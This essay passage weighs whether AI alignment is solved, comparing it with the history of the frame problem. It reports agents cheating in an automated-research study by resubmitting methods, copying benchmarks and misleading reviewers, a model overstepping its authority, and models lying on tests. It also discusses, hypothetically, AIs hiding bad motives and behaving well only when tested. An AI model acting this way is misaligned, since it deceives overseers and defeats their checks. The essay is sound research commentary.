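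He wanted only a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, and he did not think anyone had completely solved even that problem. He also wrote, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value." During the discussion he added that getting an AI to care seemed to him the hard part of alignment, and that nobody had solved it.

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictive model, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Another reply explained why preferences might be harder. Training can correct an AI's false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions. But an AI that doesn't care about people can predict the movements of the planets as well as one that does, so training it to predict well doesn't correct its indifference.

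The two sides also disagreed about what MIRI had originally claimed. Barnett quoted Soares's 2016 paper, which states that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task", and a 2017 talk in which Soares treated choosing the right objective and getting an AI to pursue it as separate tasks. But Barnett also quoted a 2017 MIRI agenda, which states that an AI smart enough to work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them. In the same passage, MIRI calls it implausible to write out people's full intentions by hand and proposes that machines learn them from data. Barnett was therefore right that MIRI had described both difficulties, and Yudkowsky was right that the worry about motivation was not an afterthought.

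Some of the disagreement was about why the complexity of human values matters. If a designer had to write every value into a program, the program would be very long and one omission could ruin it. With a good language model, the designer could instead write a short instruction to ask the model which outcome is better, which is much less work to specify. But somebody must still build a system that reliably follows the instruction. Knowledge alone does not change behaviour, as in the example of the coffee robot that breaks a vase it knows about.

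A model that rates outcomes also needs a description of each outcome. If the home robot puts the pill in the medicine cabinet, the model may rate the outcome highly because the description leaves out why the pill was beside the kettle. To use the model safely, somebody has to know what to include in the description, which is the relevance problem again.

How hard a system searches for highly rated plans also matters. Suppose the model gives its top rating to one terrible plan in every 10,000. Someone who asks about a single plan will probably never notice the problem. A program that compares a million plans and chooses the highest-rated will have about 100 terrible ones at the top of its list. Early writers on alignment called a related difficulty edge instantiation. Barnett mentions it, but GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions are little evidence about it.

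For an assistant that carries out everyday requests, these assumptions usually hold well enough. A year later, Barnett restated his point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what their users mean instead of following instructions to a literal extreme. For current assistants, that removes much of the old worry about literal-minded genies. The worry about a far more capable system with goals of its own remains, and Barnett never claimed otherwise.

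### Training on human feedback

Developers had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback. Usually, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Few people have claimed outright that this method settles the choice of objective, even though nobody has to write the objective by hand. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) comes close, arguing that researchers can directly penalise a system for behaviour that conflicts with human values. Evolution had no such direct control, so Pope thought its failure to align us with its "objective" was weak evidence about AI. His argument concerns how much control training gives, and it doesn't imply that people will always know what to penalise.

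Feedback improves on a list of penalties because a person who sees a broken vase can mark the robot down even if nobody thought of vases beforehand. But the person has to notice the damage and judge it correctly, and may prefer an answer because it is flattering. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) objected that methods which depend on human supervision will fail when models do things people can't evaluate. Feedback therefore provides a usable objective for work that people can check, such as a recipe, but leaves the original question open for work they can't, such as a million lines of code to be reviewed in an afternoon.

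### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines whether AI agents can do alignment research themselves. The word "well-characterized" limits the title's claim, as Schubert's subtitle limited his. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the study.

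The researchers chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, power seeking, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They paired each failure with a small open-weight model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour, and shared its score with the others. The agents could not use benchmark data or train the model on a stronger model's answers, and a monitor checked their code.

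For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model resists 40 per cent of attacks before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

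The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Models trained with their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a program in which one AI tries to make another misbehave in conversation. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because the researchers did not use Petri to choose these methods.

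Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed random error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

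A smaller experiment was closer to a developer's real situation. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence that the change would carry over to other situations.

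All these experiments concern a narrow version of alignment in which people already know the failures and can measure them. The main added assumption is that the benchmarks represent the behaviour people care about. The choice of benchmarks mattered a good deal, since results did not generalise when training used only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests only approximate misbehaviour in real use and that they did not check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks.

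They also name unknown and rare failures as a danger, because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a single test could take the whole 48 hours in which these agents tried many methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

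Monitoring also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods reported as successes came from these attempts. But the monitor could count only the cheating it recognised, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

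For a developer who wants to reduce known faults in a model, the assumptions are reasonable and the result is useful. It may also speed up work on harder problems. It does not remove the concern about failures that nobody has identified or can measure, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Solved, solvable or not yet encountered

In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" (Leike, 2026). He had been nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning often lied or cheated on tests. By the end of the year, automated audits showed large improvements at several companies, and fairly simple changes to the training data had worked well. He reported that one group of failures, called agentic misalignment, had fallen to essentially zero from Claude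 Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

That figure depends on the situations in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, often overstepped its authority when Qu and colleagues tested it in Claude Code. Both results can be correct, because blackmailing somebody and deleting a file without permission are different failures.

Leike described present work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. He said the hard problem, supervising models whose actions people can't understand, remained unsolved. But he argued that people don't need to solve it directly. They only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. He reasoned that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, this AI could too.

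This argument, like Carlsmith's, explains why solving a narrower problem would help with the wider one. It requires an AI that can be trusted to do research and enough time for it to do the work, and Leike warned that rapid progress in AI might leave little time. He also reported that his team had made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear standards of success. Much of alignment research consists of such tasks, though he thought researchers could make many parts of it measurable.

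A commenter also objected that human science corrects many of its mistakes because different groups make different ones, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain error 10 per cent of the time will all miss it in only 1 of 1,000 cases, but three copies that miss it in the same cases will all miss it in 100. Repeating an experiment many times, as Leike suggested, reduces chance errors but does not correct a shared error of judgement.

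Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, was more worried about the same evidence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. He divides the remaining problem into outer and inner alignment. He describes outer alignment as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Inner alignment means ensuring that a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply where nobody can check. Developers have not yet really faced the outer problem. They have faced the inner one only in an easy form, because misaligned models have so far tended to reveal their reasoning.

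In early 2024, Hubinger had named three possible causes of inner misalignment and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. Nearly two years later he returned to them:

| Possible cause | Estimate in 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model only to predict text | 5–10% | lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | seen only in easily detected forms |
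| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | hardly tested yet |

Hubinger thinks long tasks are the most worrying because they can reward an AI for gathering resources and power. For example, an AI trained to make a business profitable over many years may develop long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training so that developers don't change those goals. He also supports using automated researchers, but thinks people must work on the hard parts themselves too, because they may need some of the answers to align the automated researchers.

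Others are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even without further progress on alignment. But few people would call a problem solved if it left a 5 per cent risk of extinction.

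### How good a precedent is the frame problem?

In both histories, one name has covered several problems. In the pseudonymous essay *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, plex (2026) argues that "alignment" originally meant building minds that would stay safe even if they became far more capable than people, but that many companies and researchers now use it for the easier task of getting products to do roughly what users ask. If that history is right, the meaning of "alignment" shifted in the opposite direction from that of "frame problem", which started narrow and broadened. Logicians could truthfully say they had solved the problem McCarthy and Hayes named, but a company that called alignment solved because its assistant behaved well could not defend its claim in the same way.

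Commenters on plex's essay objected to its standard that a system is not aligned if somebody can use it to write code that breaks other models' safeguards. A safety researcher may need such code to test a defence, and the model may be unable to tell who is asking. Society could also prevent dangerous uses in other ways, such as surveillance. These are good objections, but they don't affect the distinction between a safe product and a safe superintelligence.

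The closest parallel is in the added assumptions. Successor state axioms work when the list of causes is complete, and the automated researchers' results matter most when the benchmarks cover the important failures. In both cases, people measured success on the narrowed problem. A formalism that predicted Fred's death had passed a real test, but Kautz's missing car could still expose a fault in it. Similarly, a model that passes ten sets of benchmarks has improved, but an eleventh may still reveal a new problem.

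Chen and colleagues and Leike state plainly what remains open, so the danger lies in how other people repeat their claims. The comparison with the frame problem doesn't support accusing researchers of quietly replacing a hard problem with an easy one. The logicians didn't do this either, since other people widened the frame problem after the logicians had named it.

The wide problems also differ in kind. Dennett and Fodor mainly wanted to explain how minds find what is relevant, so an engineer could often leave their question unanswered. The wide alignment problem is about what powerful machines will do, and failure could harm people whether or not they wanted an explanation.

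This difference also gives optimists an argument. Language models often pick out relevant facts although nobody has fully explained how, so perhaps developers could make AI systems safe without fully understanding them. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, makes a similar comparison with image models, which classify some pictures in ways no human would but can still be reliable enough to use. He thinks AI systems with strange motives might be reliable too, though he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with systems smarter than humans.

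The optimist's comparison is weakest where a system has a reason to hide its faults. A model that overlooks Dennett's bomb has no reason to hide the mistake, so testers can find it by varying the scenario. An AI that is trying to keep its goals may behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested. This difficulty has no parallel in the history of the frame problem, because a set of axioms has the same consequences whether or not a logician is checking them.

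That history does show that repeated failure can lead to success. Most early solutions to the Yale shooting problem were flawed, but each failure wasted little more than the time spent on a paper. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about alignment because he expects that people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. The precedent supports him as long as failures remain visible and cause no irreversible harm. Soares's sharp left turn and Hubinger's hidden misalignment are reasons to doubt that these conditions will last.

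### Moving the goalposts

Optimists sometimes complain that when AI achieves something critics had called difficult, the critics say the real difficulty was elsewhere. Some reviewers of Barnett's essay thought this tendency explained the defensive replies to it. One suggested that people in general find it hard to notice that they have changed their minds.

MIRI's earlier writing refutes part of this charge. Its 2017 agenda had already distinguished knowing the intended goals from pursuing them. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published the year before GPT-4 appeared, Soares (2022) wrote that aiming an advanced AI at anything looked harder than choosing where to aim it. But neither text specified how much easier alignment would become if machines could judge outcomes well, so people can agree on what MIRI wrote and still disagree about how much GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's view.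 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language abilities so early.

Optimists can move the goalposts too, by replacing the original problem with one they can solve. Leike has a good answer to this charge, because in 2023, while at OpenAI, he had already said that people needed to align the next generation of AI, not a system vastly smarter than themselves. Critics may doubt that solving this easier problem will lead to a solution of the harder one, but he chose the easier problem before seeing the results.

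Hubinger's three predictions are better still, because they name causes and give probabilities, and he lowered one of those probabilities when the evidence went against it. The prediction about long tasks is less precise than it could be, because it doesn't specify how much training would count as a fair test. If a model trained to run businesses behaved well, a critic could reply that the training had been too short. Agreeing on an amount beforehand would prevent this.

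A model that behaves well could still be either safe or hiding bad motives. Researchers can learn how much passing an audit should reassure them by first testing the audit on models they have deliberately given bad motives. Suppose we think a new model has a 20 per cent chance of hiding bad motives, and the audit never flags a safe model. If the audit catches 90 per cent of models with bad motives, a pass reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent, the chance is still about 15 per cent. Planted motives may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the two sides would need to agree on a realistic detection rate before seeing the result.
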